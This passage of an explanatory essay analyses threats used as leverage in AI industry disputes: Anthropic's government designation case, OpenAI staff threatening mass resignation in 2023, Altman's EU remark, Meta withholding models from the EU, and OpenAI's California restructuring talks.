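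Carrying out a threat against one supplier can also be worthwhile, even when it hurts the party that made it, if it persuades other suppliers to comply. Lin thought officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. In October, 17 former national security officials supporting Anthropic's case warned the appeals court that the designation could discourage other developers from setting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. This was a prediction, and it would be hard to confirm, because a developer that quietly omitted a limit from its next contract would leave little evidence that the threat had influenced it.

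Some of the rivals' staff took Anthropic's side. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their companies to hold to the same two limits. In a brief to the California court, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's measures would discourage experts from openly discussing the dangers of AI. In March, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over its agreement with the department. The letter and the brief put pressure on the companies and the government but did not threaten a mass departure, and Kalinowski's resignation did not come with a demand that OpenAI could meet to keep her.

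Staff pressure had achieved more at Google in 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a military contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. The contract was small, so giving it up cost Google little. Google removed the promise from its principles in February 2025.

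### When almost the whole staff threatens to leave

The clearest case of AI staff succeeding with a threat to quit was at OpenAI. On Friday, 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By the end of the following Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. They demanded that the whole board resign, that new independent directors replace it, and that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, return.

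Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group, and the employees wrote in their letter that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. The risk of resigning alone, and losing a good job without achieving anything, usually weakens a group's threat to leave. Here, each person could expect to move with their colleagues.

Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that it had agreed in principle to bring Altman back. Three of the four remaining directors left the board. The staff got most of what they had asked for within two days, but the board obtained concessions in return. Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their board seats, and Altman accepted an outside investigation.

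For the directors, *h* was very large. An employer that loses 5 percent of its staff can usually hire replacements and have the others train them, but one that loses 90 percent has few people left to do the training. Very few researchers anywhere could have rebuilt OpenAI's models. The departure might not have slowed the research, because the same people could have taken much of their knowledge to Microsoft, where the board would have had no say in how they used it.

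The letter claimed that directors had said destroying the company could be consistent with its mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity. A director who believed the work was dangerous might accept the loss of the company, but would gain little if a larger company continued the work.

The staff also had good reasons to stay if the board gave in, which made *q* low. Many hoped to sell shares in a planned deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Some later told reporters that they had not wanted to join Microsoft. The board might have guessed this, but testing it would have risked nearly the whole company. Investors were also pressing for Altman's return, so the letter was not the only cause of the board's reversal.

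Staff who are hard to replace can use the threat of leaving for many purposes. The OpenAI letter did not ask for stronger safety terms, and its success weakened a board whose job included restraining the company. A similar threat over military uses or a dangerous model would need the same near-unanimity, because if staff were divided over the demand, enough of them would stay for the company to continue.

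Being hard to replace had a different effect in Anthropic's dispute. The government's need for the company's Mythos model kept the two sides talking but did not get the designation lifted. Anthropic announced Mythos, which has advanced cybersecurity skills, in April 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it that month, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

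### Threats to leave a country or state

Altman made a less successful threat on behalf of OpenAI in May 2023. While the European Union was drafting its AI Act, he told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. He worried that the law would classify systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk, which carries heavier duties. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible for the law, accused him of attempting blackmail. Two days after the remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

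His original words could also be read as a warning, because a company that cannot legally offer a product has to withdraw it. But Breton treated them as a threat, and not a very believable one. By leaving, OpenAI would have given up a market of about 450 million people to its rivals. EU lawmakers could expect many of those rivals to stay, so *h* was modest as well.

OpenAI's ordinary lobbying appears to have achieved more than its threat to leave. The company had privately argued that general-purpose systems should not automatically count as high-risk, and the version of the law that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat them that way. The final law, adopted in 2024, gave such systems a separate set of duties. Many other companies and several governments had lobbied too, so OpenAI's influence is uncertain, but nothing suggests that the threat to leave helped.

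A threat to withhold one product is more credible than a threat to leave a whole market. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next multimodal AI models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Meta had less to lose by following through because it could keep running Facebook and Instagram there, but this also put less pressure on European regulators.

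In 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure its for-profit business, which critics feared would weaken the non-profit's control over safety. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state resisted the plan. The company denied having any plans to leave.

Bonta and OpenAI settled in October. Bonta agreed not to oppose the new structure, and OpenAI accepted conditions on safety oversight and promised to stay in California. Bonta announced that promise as one of the concessions he had won. Altman said he had told Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued. The reported discussions about leaving may have made Bonta more willing to settle, but he had other reasons to want a settlement.
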